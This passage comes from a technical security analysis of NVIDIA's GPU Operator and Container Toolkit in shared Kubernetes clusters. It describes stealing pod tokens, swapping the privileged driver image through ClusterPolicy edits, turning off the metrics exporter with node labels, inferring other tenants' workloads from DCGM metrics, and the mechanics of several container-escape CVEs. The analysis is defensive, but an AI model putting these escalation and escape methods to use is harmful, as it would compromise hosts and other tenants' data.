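Narrowing permissions can also cause faults. In version 24.6.1, NVIDIA fixed access rules that had prevented one account from reading configuration objects and the validator from looking up the driver DaemonSet. On OpenShift, the validator's blocked lookup triggered false alarms about failed drivers.

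A single controller pod exposes its token on only one node at a time. In hsinhoyeh's manifests, the pod prefers control-plane nodes but doesn't require them. On managed services, where the provider keeps control-plane machines out of the cluster's node list, the pod runs on an ordinary node, possibly beside tenants' workloads.

### The agents on each node

The operands have their own accounts, with narrower roles than the controller's. The table shows the access their documented tasks require, with the 2023 permissions marked by version. A dash means none of these tasks needs that access.

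| Component | Runs on | Nodes | Pods | Secrets and access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | One node | Labels and cordons | Deletes GPU pods during driver upgrades | Creates and deletes cluster-wide roles; every verb on Secrets (23.3.2) |
| Driver manager | GPU nodes | Labels, cordons and uncordons | Evicts GPU pods | — |
| MIG Manager | Nodes with MIG-capable GPUs | Labels | Restarts the validator | — |
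| GPU Feature Discovery | GPU nodes | Labels, indirectly | — | — |
| Node Feature Discovery | All matching nodes | Labels; every verb (23.3.2) | Every verb (23.3.2) | Every verb (23.3.2) |
| Validator | GPU nodes | — | Reads the driver DaemonSet | — |
| DCGM Exporter | GPU nodes | — | Reads all pods, if pod labels or UIDs are on | — |

Of the current agents, the driver manager is probably the most useful to an attacker. To empty a node for a new driver, it cordons the node (closes it to new pods) and evicts the GPU pods there, whichever tenant's namespace they belong to, so its account needs permission to evict pods across the cluster. RBAC can't restrict an account to one node, so the account can also cordon every other node.

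Together, these two tasks are enough to steal a pod. An attacker with root on one GPU node could use the driver pod's token to cordon all other nodes and evict the operator's controller. If the controller can run on the attacker's node, Kubernetes would restart it there, and the attacker could copy its token. Taints that reserve GPU nodes for GPU jobs would normally keep the controller off that node, but an account that can update nodes can remove them. Unit 42 demonstrated pod stealing with other vendors' DaemonSets, not with NVIDIA's. The checks that EKS and AKS added wouldn't stop this attack, because they apply only to those platforms' own accounts.

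GPU Feature Discovery can do less. It writes its findings to a NodeFeature object, which Node Feature Discovery's central service turns into node labels. An attacker with GPU Feature Discovery's token could probably write false findings for other nodes, but couldn't cordon them or access pods.

### Choosing the image that runs as root

An attacker who is allowed to edit the operator's configuration doesn't need to steal a token. Suppose a company lets a monitoring engineer edit the ClusterPolicy to adjust GPU metrics, but the engineer cannot create pods or access the operator's namespace.

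The ClusterPolicy specifies the driver image in three text fields, `repository`, `image` and `version`. The engineer uploads a modified driver image to their own registry and changes `repository` from `nvcr.io/nvidia` to that registry. The controller detects the change and updates the driver DaemonSet. Kubernetes checks that the controller has permission to do this, which it does, but never checks whether the engineer may create pods. The operator's namespace accepts privileged pods, so the new image starts with root-level access. The upgrade controller then repeats this on the other GPU nodes.

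Tenants would notice their jobs stopping, but it would look like an ordinary driver upgrade. Since version 26.7.0, the upgrade controller leaves jobs running only if the driver's configuration hasn't changed. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention could instead change the image of the Container Toolkit, which also runs privileged and has the same three fields in the ClusterPolicy. In hsinhoyeh's manifests, operands other than the driver update one node at a time by default, without evicting GPU jobs.

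The newer NVIDIADriver resource allows a more precise attack. It has the same image fields plus a node selector, so administrators can run different drivers on different nodes. In a cluster that uses these resources, someone with permission to create one could select a single tenant's node and leave the rest on the default driver. According to NVIDIA's description of a fix in version 26.7.2, the operator now reassigns a node whenever a label used in any of these selectors changes. Someone with permission only to label nodes could therefore move a node to another driver that an administrator has already defined, but couldn't introduce a new image.

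RBAC grants access to whole objects, so it can't let the engineer edit the metrics fields while forbidding changes to the image fields. *KubeFence* (2025) tests a finer method, which analyses an operator and generates a policy that allows only the API features the operator needs. Across several popular applications, this reduced the attack surface by an average of 35% compared with RBAC. Without such a policy, anyone who can edit a ClusterPolicy or NVIDIADriver can in practice become root on the GPU nodes, so administrators should grant that permission as sparingly as root access.

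### Node labels as switches

The operator turns individual operands on and off through node labels that begin with `nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.`. Each operand's DaemonSet selects nodes where its label is `true`. Running `kubectl label node <name> nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.dcgm-exporter=false --overwrite` therefore removes the exporter from that node. NVIDIA's instructions for resetting H100 GPUs after a certain driver upgrade use these labels to pause five operands, including the device plugin and MIG Manager.

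During an upgrade, the driver manager sets the same labels to a value containing `paused-for-driver-upgrade`, so the DaemonSets no longer match the node and Kubernetes removes their pods. Until version 26.3.2, losing the connection to the API at the wrong moment could leave that value in place and keep the operands from restarting. Version 26.7.1 fixed a similar fault in MIG Manager.

Anyone who can update nodes can cause the same outage on purpose. They could also turn off DCGM Exporter on a node before misusing its GPUs, leaving a gap in the graphs where administrators might otherwise see unexpected load. Since version 26.7.0, administrators can attach their own GPU programs to this system with the label `nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.client`. The operator then restarts those programs during driver upgrades and MIG changes.

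### Reading every pod and reaching every GPU

DCGM Exporter normally gets pod information from the kubelet on its node. Version 26.3.2 added two options, `enablePodLabels` and `enablePodUID`, which attach a pod's labels or unique identifier to its GPU metrics. If an administrator enables either, the operator creates a ClusterRole called `nvidia-dcgm-exporter-read-pods` and gives it to the exporter's account, which can then `get`, `list` and `watch` pods throughout the cluster.

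An attacker who takes the token from one GPU node can read every tenant's pod definitions, including those of pods on nodes without GPUs. These definitions contain image names, start commands, the names of Secrets and any environment variables written directly into the manifest. Developers sometimes put passwords in those variables instead of in Secrets. The role doesn't allow the attacker to read the Secrets themselves or change any pod.

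NVIDIA recommends limiting the labels with `podLabelAllowlistRegex`, mainly to keep the number of time series down. The setting also reduces what the labels reveal to people who read the metrics, but the account can still read every pod in full.

Access to GPUs can also depend on a pod's namespace. When the NRI plugin is enabled, the toolkit setting `NRI_MANAGEMENT_CDI_DEVICE_NAMESPACES`, added in version 26.7.0, lists the namespaces whose pods may request management access. By default, it lists only the operator's own namespace. If an administrator adds another namespace, for example because a third-party monitoring agent runs there, anyone who can create pods in that namespace can access every GPU on a node, including those that Kubernetes has assigned to other tenants.

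The list is in the toolkit's environment settings, which administrators can change through the ClusterPolicy. The monitoring engineer from the earlier example could add a tenant's namespace without replacing any image. The list has no effect on clusters that don't use the NRI plugin.

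## What GPU metrics publish about tenants

An attacker needs a stolen token to read pod definitions through DCGM Exporter's service account, but anyone who can connect to the exporter over the network can usually read its metrics, which include the names of tenants' pods. Administrators run the exporter to see which job is using which GPU and how heavily, and a curious tenant would want the same information.

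### One line of output

The exporter serves a page of plain text at `/metrics`. Each reading takes up one line, with a name, a set of labels in braces and a value. Here is a shortened line from NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPUs in Kubernetes with DCGM*, from about 2022:

`DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE{gpu="0", … pod="dcgmproftester"} 24.523000`

The full line has these parts:

| Part | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
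| Name | `DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE` | The card's power draw |
| `gpu` | `0` | The GPU's number within the server |
| `UUID` | Begins `GPU-f2767511` | A unique identifier for this card |
| `device` | `nvidia0` | The card's device file on the node |
| `modelName` | `Tesla V100-SXM2-16GB` | The GPU model |
| `Hostname` | `dcgm-exporter-1641419650-jxqn2` | Here the exporter pod's own name; in other setups, the node's |
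| `container` | `dcgmproftester11` | The container that holds the GPU |
| `namespace` | `default` | The Kubernetes namespace of its pod |
| `pod` | `dcgmproftester` | The pod's name |
| Value | `24.523000` | Watts |

The names reveal more than the number. They show which program the pod runs, because `dcgmproftester` is NVIDIA's own load generator and, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the 11 at the end is the program's CUDA version. A V100 of this type can draw up to 300 watts, so at 24.5 watts the program was doing almost nothing. Tenants' own names can be just as informative. A pod called `fraud-model-retrain-0` in a namespace called `acme-bank` (both invented) would identify a customer and a project even without the readings.

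The exporter leaves out pod names by default when run on its own. NVIDIA's Helm chart, a package for installing the exporter on Kubernetes, turns them on, as does the manifest in Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*.

### What the readings disclose

NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists 25 readings in the default configuration, plus the driver version as a label. The most informative fall into these groups:

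| Group | Default fields | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL`, `DCGM_FI_PROF_GR_ENGINE_ACTIVE` | When a job starts, pauses and ends |
| Memory in use | `DCGM_FI_DEV_FB_USED` | Roughly how large the job is |
| Memory activity | `DCGM_FI_PROF_DRAM_ACTIVE` | How much of the time the job moves data in and out of GPU memory |
| Power and energy | `DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE`, `DCGM_FI_DEV_TOTAL_ENERGY_CONSUMPTION` | How hard the card is working |
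| Tensor cores | `DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE` | Whether the job does the matrix arithmetic typical of neural networks |
| PCIe traffic | `DCGM_FI_PROF_PCIE_TX_BYTES`, `DCGM_FI_PROF_PCIE_RX_BYTES` | When data moves between the GPU and the rest of the server |
| NVLink traffic | `DCGM_FI_DEV_NVLINK_BANDWIDTH_TOTAL` | Whether the job spans several GPUs |
| Video engines | `DCGM_FI_DEV_ENC_UTIL`, `DCGM_FI_DEV_DEC_UTIL` | Whether the job processes video |
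| Errors | `DCGM_FI_DEV_XID_ERRORS` | Whether a program crashed or the hardware failed |
| Driver version | `DCGM_FI_DRIVER_VERSION` | Which published driver flaws the node may still have |

The driver version says nothing about tenants, but it would help an attacker choose an exploit without first getting a container onto the node.

The energy field can reveal short bursts that other readings miss. According to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, it counts millijoules since the driver last loaded. If it rises by 9,000,000 in 30 seconds, the card averaged 300 watts over that time, even if the power reading was taken in a quiet moment.

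Sample output in *Profiling* shows NVIDIA's load generator keeping the tensor cores about 93% active while memory activity stays at zero. Real training jobs must move data through GPU memory, so these two readings together would probably identify a synthetic test even without the pod's name.

An administrator can also turn on separate readings for the units that handle 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers and neural networks mostly use shorter ones, so these readings would help someone with access to the metrics tell the two workloads apart.

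Without the `SYS_ADMIN` capability, the exporter stops publishing the profiling metrics, whose names contain `PROF`, including the tensor-core, memory-activity and PCIe readings. It still publishes overall utilisation, memory in use and power.

### Who can read them

The exporter listens on port 9400 and by default uses unencrypted HTTP and requires no password. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* describes an option, `--web-config-file`, that adds encryption or a password. NVIDIA requires this option for the exporter's debugging pages because they can expose host, process or workload data, but not for the metrics page, which identifies workloads by design.

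NVIDIA's benchmarking tool, AIPerf, relies on pods being able to reach the DCGM exporter by default. In the example in NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry on Kubernetes*, an ordinary pod fetches `http://dcgm-exporter.gpu-operator.svc.cluster.local:9400/metrics` from an exporter in another namespace without presenting credentials. A tenant can do the same with one `curl` command. NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice covers only whether the address resolves, whether the network policy allows the connection and whether the exporter is listening at that path.

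The address in that example belongs to a Kubernetes Service, which may spread requests across the exporters on all GPU nodes. A tenant who repeats the request would then get readings from one node after another. If the administrator sets `internalTrafficPolicy: Local`, each request goes to the exporter on the tenant's own node, so the tenant always sees readings for the other tenants on that node.

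By default, the exporter requests new readings every 30 seconds and returns the latest stored value in between. AIPerf fetches the page every 333 milliseconds, so it would receive the same reading about 90 times. An administrator can shorten the exporter's interval to get better graphs, and DCGM can sample as often as every 100 milliseconds. But a shorter interval also gives everyone who can reach the port a more detailed record of tenants' activity.

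People with access to Prometheus can read current and past GPU metrics without reaching the exporter. Prometheus keeps 15 days of readings by default and accepts queries without a login unless an administrator adds one. Yandex Cloud's *NVIDIA DCGM Dashboard with MIG metrics* uses one query to list every pod that uses a GPU, with its node, namespace, container and GPU memory, and another to list the pods whose GPUs are less than 30% busy. These tables help administrators find wasted GPUs, but if a provider lets customers run their own queries against the same Prometheus server, each customer can build the same tables about all the others.

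### Options that add readers or names

Three newer options widen access to the metrics or add detail about tenants. An administrator has to turn each of them on.

In version 26.3.0 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA added a `hostNetwork` option for the exporter that moves port 9400 onto the node's network. The exporter listens on every address, so if the node has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can read its metrics. With many network plugins, Kubernetes network policies don't apply to pods on the host network, so the administrator has to restrict the port with the node's firewall instead. NVIDIA advises using the option only when Prometheus needs to reach the exporter on the node's network.

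With pod labels and unique identifiers turned on, the metrics include both alongside the pod's name. Teams use labels to record details such as an application's name, version or owner. Kubernetes gives each replacement pod a new identifier, so anyone reading the metrics can count replacements even when the name stays the same.

Job mapping, available from version 25.10.1, is for clusters where a batch scheduler assigns the GPUs. The scheduler writes files that record which job has which GPU, by default under `/var/lib/dcgm-exporter/job-mapping`, and the exporter adds the job's number as the label `hpc_job`. An outsider can learn little from the number alone, but the widely used scheduler Slurm by default lets every user list other people's jobs with their owners' names, so another user of the same cluster could match GPU readings to a person.

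### Two tenants on one GPU

When a pod has a GPU to itself, all of the card's readings describe that pod. With time-slicing, several pods take turns on the card, so its readings no longer describe a single pod. An administrator can, for example, have each GPU count as four, and Kubernetes then gives the four shares to different pods. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that the shares have no memory isolation and that the exporter does not support associating metrics with containers in this mode. AWS also lists per-container metrics as a limitation of time-slicing.

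The exporter can still put pod names on the readings, which makes them look more specific than they are. A proposed code change, *feat: add support for gpu sharing metrics in k8s*, describes a fault in which the exporter named only one of the pods sharing a GPU, and the pod it named could change between readings. A reading could therefore carry one tenant's name when most of the load came from another. The proposal also added an option, now part of the exporter, that copies each reading once per share and numbers the copies with a `vgpu` label.

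In the NVIDIA forum thread *DCGM-Exporter*, a user described trying this option with two pods running a matrix multiplication test. The GPU was 95% busy, and the exporter reported 95% for each pod, with identical power and temperature. The test alone is weak evidence because NVIDIA replied that DCGM doesn't support this GPU, the GB10. But supported cards should behave the same way, because according to the proposal, the option copies the whole GPU's reading.

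Filtering dashboards by namespace, a common way to separate tenants in monitoring, does not fully hide tenants' load from each other on a time-sliced GPU. Each customer sees only the lines with its own pods' names, but those lines copy the reading for the whole card. A customer who knows its own use can subtract it to estimate the other tenants' combined load.

In this example, with invented numbers, two tenants share an 80 GiB GPU:

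| | Whole GPU, as published | Tenant's own use | Left for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time busy | 95% | 30% | 65% |
| Memory in use | 62 GiB | 20 GiB | 42 GiB |

Subtracting the busy times makes sense because time-sliced programs take turns using the GPU. With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, another way to share a GPU, programs can run at the same time, so the neighbour could have been busy between 65% and 95% of the time.

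The estimates have several sources of error:

- If the GPU has more than two users, the result is the total for all the others.
- The tenant may not know its own share of the busy time precisely. A reply in the forum thread *Questions on per-process GPU utilization* states that per-process figures are not accurate. If the tenant's true share were anywhere from 25% to 35%, the neighbour's would be from 60% to 70%.
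- The published reading can be up to 30 seconds old, while the tenant's own figure may be from this second.
- The driver uses some GPU memory for each program, which the tenant's own software may not count. Many AI frameworks also hold on to memory they have finished with, so 42 GiB is probably more than the neighbour's model and data take up.

The tenant can avoid much of the error by temporarily stopping its job and reading the GPU's total. Once the program exits, it uses no GPU memory, so any memory still in use belongs to the neighbour or the driver. Busy time is harder to interpret, because the neighbour's job may run faster when it no longer has to share GPU time.

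A tenant can often see a shared card's total utilisation and memory use without the exporter, by running `nvidia-smi` in its own container. An unfiltered metrics page adds the names of the other pods using the card. Kubernetes' documentation on time-slicing shows two containers on one GPU seeing the same UUID, so a tenant can look up its card's UUID on the page and find the other pods listed there. The page also covers GPUs that the tenant has no access to.

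Publishing true per-pod figures would fix the attribution problem for administrators, but it would also let a reader of the unfiltered page see each pod's figures directly, without subtraction. *feat(dcgm-exporter): expose per-pod GPU util config in ClusterPolicy* (zbennett10, 2026) proposed such figures for time-sliced GPUs. The exporter would need `hostPID`, as in Splunk's manifest, to match processes to pods. In April 2026 the proposal was still waiting for NVIDIA to accept a related change to the exporter.

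### GPUs divided with MIG

Each partition of a MIG card, called an instance, has its own memory, and DCGM can measure some activity separately for each one. Sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* guide lists engine, tensor-core and memory activity and errors separately for a small instance on an A100. Power, temperature, clock speeds, PCIe and NVLink traffic appear only for the whole card.

That sample comes from an early version, which also reported memory in use only for the whole card. Later output, which a Google Cloud user posted in *Dcgm-exporter in gke doesnot gives pods,namespace,container names in metrics of mig*, reports it for each instance. The pod and namespace labels were blank in that cluster, so the separate readings didn't show whose they were.

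When the metrics page is unfiltered and its labels work, MIG makes tenants easier to watch than time-slicing does, because each tenant's activity has its own line. But filtering by namespace works better with MIG, because a tenant's lines for engine activity and memory no longer include its neighbours' use. Readings for the whole card can still get through the filter. Yandex Cloud's dashboard matches pods to MIG instances using the GPU's clock-speed reading, which all the instances share. The exporter must therefore attach that shared reading to each tenant's pod, and it may do the same with power.

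If a tenant can also see engine activity for the whole card, it can use subtraction to estimate another tenant's activity under MIG as well. An example in *Profiling* splits an A100 into two instances, each with 42 of the 98 processors available to MIG. Engine activity is 0.845 for the whole card and 0.986 for the first instance. A tenant in the first instance could calculate the second's activity as (98 × 0.845 − 42 × 0.986) ÷ 42, or about 0.986, close to NVIDIA's actual reading of 0.985.

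The calculation is less dependable when the instances differ in size. A user who tried NVIDIA's method on such a card reports in *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation* that the weighted readings didn't add up to the total. By default, the exporter currently selects only the instances on a MIG card, so a tenant would see the card's overall engine activity only if the administrator had added it. Power is harder to divide because the card draws some even when idle, and no single instance accounts for that draw.

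### From readings to workloads

Pod names can identify a workload, but tenants can choose uninformative names. It is less clear how much someone could infer from the metric values alone. NVIDIA describes its profiling metrics as averages over an interval, "not a kernel trace" (a kernel here is a function that runs on the GPU), and says they can't show which instruction or line of code produced a value. A tensor-core reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the processors were fully busy for the whole interval, all of them were 20% busy, or all of them were fully busy for a fifth of the time.

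NVIDIA's caution applies to single readings, but a tenant who watches the port for a day at the default interval collects 2,880 values of each metric. Training jobs repeat the same steps thousands of times and pause to save their progress, while the load on a service that answers users' requests tends to follow the time of day. Such patterns might be enough to tell training from serving, or even one model from another. The documentation defines each field but gives no way to estimate how often such guesses would be right. That estimate requires experiments on known workloads.

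## Container escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Metrics give a tenant only clues about its neighbours. To read their data or copy their models, the tenant needs access to the host. Since 2024, flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit have several times made that access possible for an attacker who controls only a container image.

If the toolkit's root programs mishandle a file, a link or a setting in that image, they carry out the attacker's actions as root. According to Wiz, the cloud security company that found two of the most serious flaws, a tenant may run a malicious image, an intruder may plant one in a registry, or someone may trick a developer into using one. None of these requires the node to be reachable from the internet.

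### Where the image meets root

Until late 2025, the toolkit worked by default in what NVIDIA now calls legacy mode. Wiz describes how a GPU container starts in this mode:

1. The container runtime writes the container's definition, which includes its file system, start command and environment variables. Much of this comes from the image.
2. NVIDIA's own runtime program adds a hook to the definition and passes it to runc, the standard low-level program that creates containers.
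3. runc sets up the container's namespaces and cgroups, then runs the hook on the host before the tenant's program starts.
4. The hook calls `nvidia-container-cli`, which mounts GPU device files, driver libraries and tools into the container's file system.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the tenant's program.

The fourth step is the dangerous one because a root process on the host looks up and mounts paths in a directory tree where the image's author chose every file and link. Some of the restrictions that will confine the container aren't in force yet. The container's file system is an ordinary directory on the host, so a link that points above it leads to the host's own files.

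An image can also change how some types of hook behave by setting environment variables, which are named settings that a program normally inherits from whatever starts it. This difference between hook types became important in 2025.

### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

Wiz set out to learn whether customers who share a GPU could access one another's models and prompts. Its researchers looked at NVIDIA's kernel modules, which have flaws of their own, but switched to the toolkit when they saw how many opportunities it offered for a container escape. They reported a vulnerability, publicly identified as CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September.

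The flaw was in a compatibility feature for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming. An image can include its own CUDA libraries so that it works with a driver older than the one it was built for. The toolkit looked for these libraries in one directory of the image and mounted each into the container's normal library directory, where programs would find it.

It did this in two passes. In the first, it listed the matching files and resolved any links so that every path led to somewhere inside the container. In the second, it mounted those paths without checking them again. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a path can change between the check and the mount.

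Wiz found a way to change a path after the toolkit had checked it. The check accepted directories as well as files, so Wiz built an image in which the toolkit's first mount covered the directory that held the remaining libraries. The next path on the list, which had been an ordinary file during the check, was now a link that led out of the container. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the host's root directory inside the container.

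Unlike with many flaws of this kind, the attacker apparently didn't have to win a race, because the toolkit's own first mount made the change.

At this point the container could only read the host's files, which is enough to copy other tenants' data and the service account tokens on the node. Linux lets a process connect to a socket on a read-only mount, so Wiz's researchers then connected to Docker's socket and had Docker start a privileged container with full write access. On a Kubernetes node, containerd's socket would serve the same purpose.

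The attack worked with the toolkit's default configuration and required no special settings in the malicious container's manifest. It also affected gVisor, Google's container sandbox, which puts an extra layer between a program and the host's kernel. Wiz confirmed that host files could appear inside the sandbox, although the socket step would have needed adjusting on some Linux distributions.

Published scores on CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 severity scale, differ. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* gives 9.0, while OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, gives 8.3. The lower score is based on the assumption that the attack is complex and requires someone other than the attacker to take part. A tenant on a shared cluster starts the container without help, so the higher score seems closer to the real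 risk in that setting.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 1.16.2 of the toolkit fixed the vulnerability by skipping directories and links when mounting libraries. This blocked Wiz's attack, but the toolkit still mounted files from the image as root.

### CVE-2025-23359: the incomplete fix

The security company Trend Micro studied the patch in October 2024 and found that a crafted container could still access the host's file system. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing the problem, so more than one group may have found it independently. The new identifier, CVE-2025-23359, became public in February 2025.

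Trend Micro outlines an attack that uses two malicious images, whose containers share a volume (a directory both can access). The attacker exploits a race condition to reach the host's files, then uses the container runtime's socket to run commands as root. Trend Micro doesn't say which part of the patched code could still have a race condition. A Kubernetes tenant could probably set this up alone, because containers in one pod can share a volume.

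GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a public vulnerability record, includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which rates the technical impact as "total".

With NVIDIA's second fix, version 1.17.4, the toolkit stopped mounting CUDA compatibility libraries from the image unless an administrator turns on `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`. According to Trend Micro, version 1.17.4 is still exploitable with that setting on. Wiz held back the technical details of the first flaw until this fix was available. Until then, even nodes with every published update were vulnerable, though their administrators had good reason to think they were safe.

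While analysing the patch, Trend Micro also found a way to disable a host that runs Docker. When containers with several shared mounts stopped, they left entries in the host's mount table. Enough of these entries used up a system resource, so Docker couldn't start new containers and administrators couldn't log in over SSH. Trend Micro couldn't tell whether Docker or the Linux kernel was at fault. The toolkit had leaked mounts in a similar situation until NVIDIA fixed the problem in version 1.16.2.

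### Smaller flaws found in the same period

Between the two fixes, NVIDIA patched four other flaws in the toolkit. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0134* (2024) describes one that let a crafted image create unauthorised files on the host. NVIDIA traced it to links that the toolkit created at container startup, which could point outside the container's root directory. Creating files is less serious than reading the whole disk, though a file in the right place can sometimes let an attacker take over the machine.

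Version 1.17.3 fixes the other three, CVE-2024-0135 to CVE-2024-0137. NVIDIA's release notes list two changes without matching them to CVE numbers. Both concern `ldconfig`, a program that rebuilds a system's index of libraries. By default, the toolkit now accepts only the host's copy of `ldconfig`, not one supplied by the container. It also runs a temporary copy of the program, which probably keeps a container from tampering with the original.

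### CVE-2025-23266: NVIDIAScape

Some users still needed the compatibility feature that NVIDIA had turned off. According to NVIDIA's later release notes, version 1.17.5 restored it through a new hook, `enable-cuda-compat`. The next container escape came from that hook.

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on widely used products. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published *NVIDIAScape* two days later.

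This attack used an environment variable rather than mounts or a race. Wiz explains that the older type of hook, `prestart`, runs in a clean environment. The new one was a `createContainer` hook, which inherits the environment variables set in the image unless its definition prevents this, and NVIDIA's definition didn't. The standard Linux variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. The hook's working directory was the container's file system, so a single image could supply both the variable and a malicious library. Because the hook ran as root on the host, the attacker's code did too, before the container had finished starting.

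NVIDIAScape was therefore easier to exploit than either earlier flaw. Wiz needed only the library and a three-line Dockerfile. NVIDIA gave it a severity score of 9.0 in its bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces in full.

The bulletin lists all versions up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable, but those before 1.17.5 only in CDI mode. The `enable-cuda-compat` hook didn't exist before 1.17.5, so other hooks used in CDI mode must have had the same weakness. Administrators who adopted CDI early were therefore exposed to NVIDIAScape, although they were safe from CVE-2024-0132. Those who stayed with legacy mode became vulnerable to NVIDIAScape only when they installed version 1.17.5, which was released after the fix for CVE-2024-0132.

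For administrators who couldn't update immediately, NVIDIA offered a setting that turns off the `enable-cuda-compat` hook. Version 1.17.5 introduced both the hook and the setting, so the setting probably doesn't help an older toolkit in CDI mode. GPU Operator users could also install the fixed toolkit, version 1.17.8, without upgrading the operator.

NVIDIA didn't mention a security fix in the release notes for version 1.17.8, so an administrator who relied on them to decide when to update would have had little reason to hurry. NVIDIA did list a new debugging variable, `NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG`, which it added to the hooks. This may be the fix, since a hook whose definition sets its own environment no longer has to inherit one from the image.

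The same bulletin covers CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in another hook, `update-ldcache`, which rebuilds the container's library index. A crafted image could make the hook follow a link to the wrong place, which might let an attacker alter data or put the node out of service. Lei Wang and Min Yao of Huawei Cloud's Nebula Security Lab found the flaw, and NVIDIA scored it 8.5.

### CVE-2026-24260 and the list of fixed versions

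NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists code execution, privilege escalation and data tampering as possible results. It rates the attack as complex but requiring only low privileges and no help from another user. The record doesn't identify the vulnerable operation.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that version 1.19.1 of the toolkit contains the fix and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. Here, too, the release notes don't identify the security fix. The copy in NewReleases' *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* lists only ordinary fixes and features, such as better support for graphics libraries.

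The table combines the CVE records with NVIDIA's bulletins and documentation. "Up to" includes the version named. A dash means these sources contain no score or no information on whether CDI mode is affected.

| CVE | CVSS | Toolkit affected | Toolkit fixed | GPU Operator affected | GPU Operator fixed | CDI mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 or 8.3 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | Up to 24.6.1 | 24.6.2 | Not affected |
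| CVE-2024-0133 | — | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | Up to 24.6.1 | 24.6.2 | — |
| CVE-2024-0134 | — | Up to 1.16.2 | 1.17.0 | Up to 24.6.2 | 24.9.0 | — |
| CVE-2024-0135, 0136 and 0137 | — | Up to 1.17.2 | 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.0 | 24.9.1 | — |
| CVE-2025-23359 | — | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Up to 24.9.1 | 24.9.2 | Probably not affected |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 | 25.3.1 | Affected |
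| CVE-2025-23267 | 8.5 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 | 25.3.1 | Affected |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 | 26.3.2 | — |

Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator as vulnerable to NVIDIAScape, while NVIDIA lists it as the fixed version. NVIDIA is probably right, because the workaround Wiz relays is for versions older than 25.3.1.

The toolkit's version matters more than the operator's. The ClusterPolicy lets an administrator choose the toolkit image separately, so a current operator can still install an old toolkit. Some servers come with the toolkit preinstalled, and upgrading the operator may not update it. NVIDIA's list of known flaws in the operator's documentation stops at CVE-2025-23359, so someone who checks only that page would miss NVIDIAScape and the 2026 flaw.

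### What CDI changed

In legacy mode, the toolkit searched the container's file system for libraries while the container was starting. With CDI, it prepares a description from the driver files on the host, and the container runtime adds what the description lists, so the image no longer determines what root mounts. Wiz says that CDI bypasses the code behind CVE-2024-0132. CDI probably also bypasses the code behind CVE-2025-23359, since NVIDIA fixed that flaw by turning off the same library mounts.

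NVIDIA deprecated the toolkit's legacy mode in version 1.18.0, but a cluster may still run it even if its operator is recent enough to use CDI by default. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* gives a command that turns CDI off, and upgrading the operator to 25.10.0 on OpenShift doesn't turn CDI on. NVIDIA recommends that OpenShift administrators turn it on by hand.

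The hooks in a CDI description still run while the container is starting. NVIDIA's `nvidia-cdi-hook` is a `createContainer` hook, the same type that NVIDIAScape exploited, and it can work on files from the image. For example, since version 1.18.0, `update-ldcache` always creates a library index in the container, even if the image has no program to create one.

CDI therefore prevents escapes in which the image supplies the source of a mount, but not those in which the image exploits a hook. Both flaws in the July 2025 bulletin were in hooks and affected CDI mode.

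CVE-2026-24260 may be another example. The affected versions include several that use CDI by default, and the published description, unlike the one for CVE-2024-0132, doesn't exempt CDI. But the flaw could be in the legacy code, which the toolkit still contains. Until NVIDIA says which code has the flaw, administrators shouldn't rely on CDI to protect an unpatched node.

The NRI plugin, available since version 26.3.0, makes little difference to these attacks because it adds GPUs only to management containers. A tenant's ordinary GPU job gets its devices through CDI, with the same hooks, whether or not the plugin is enabled. When the plugin is enabled, the operator no longer creates the `nvidia` runtime class, so NVIDIA's runtime program no longer runs when containers start, and one fewer root program processes container definitions.

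NVIDIA has also tried to limit what an attacker can do through a hook. Version 1.17.7 moved `update-ldcache` into isolated namespaces, but that version is also affected by CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in the same hook, so the isolation evidently wasn't enough. User namespaces might help more, because the hook would then run as an unprivileged user on the host. If NVIDIA gets GPU containers working reliably with user namespaces, a flaw like NVIDIAScape would probably give an attacker an ordinary user's access to the host instead of root access.

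### From demonstrations to real attacks

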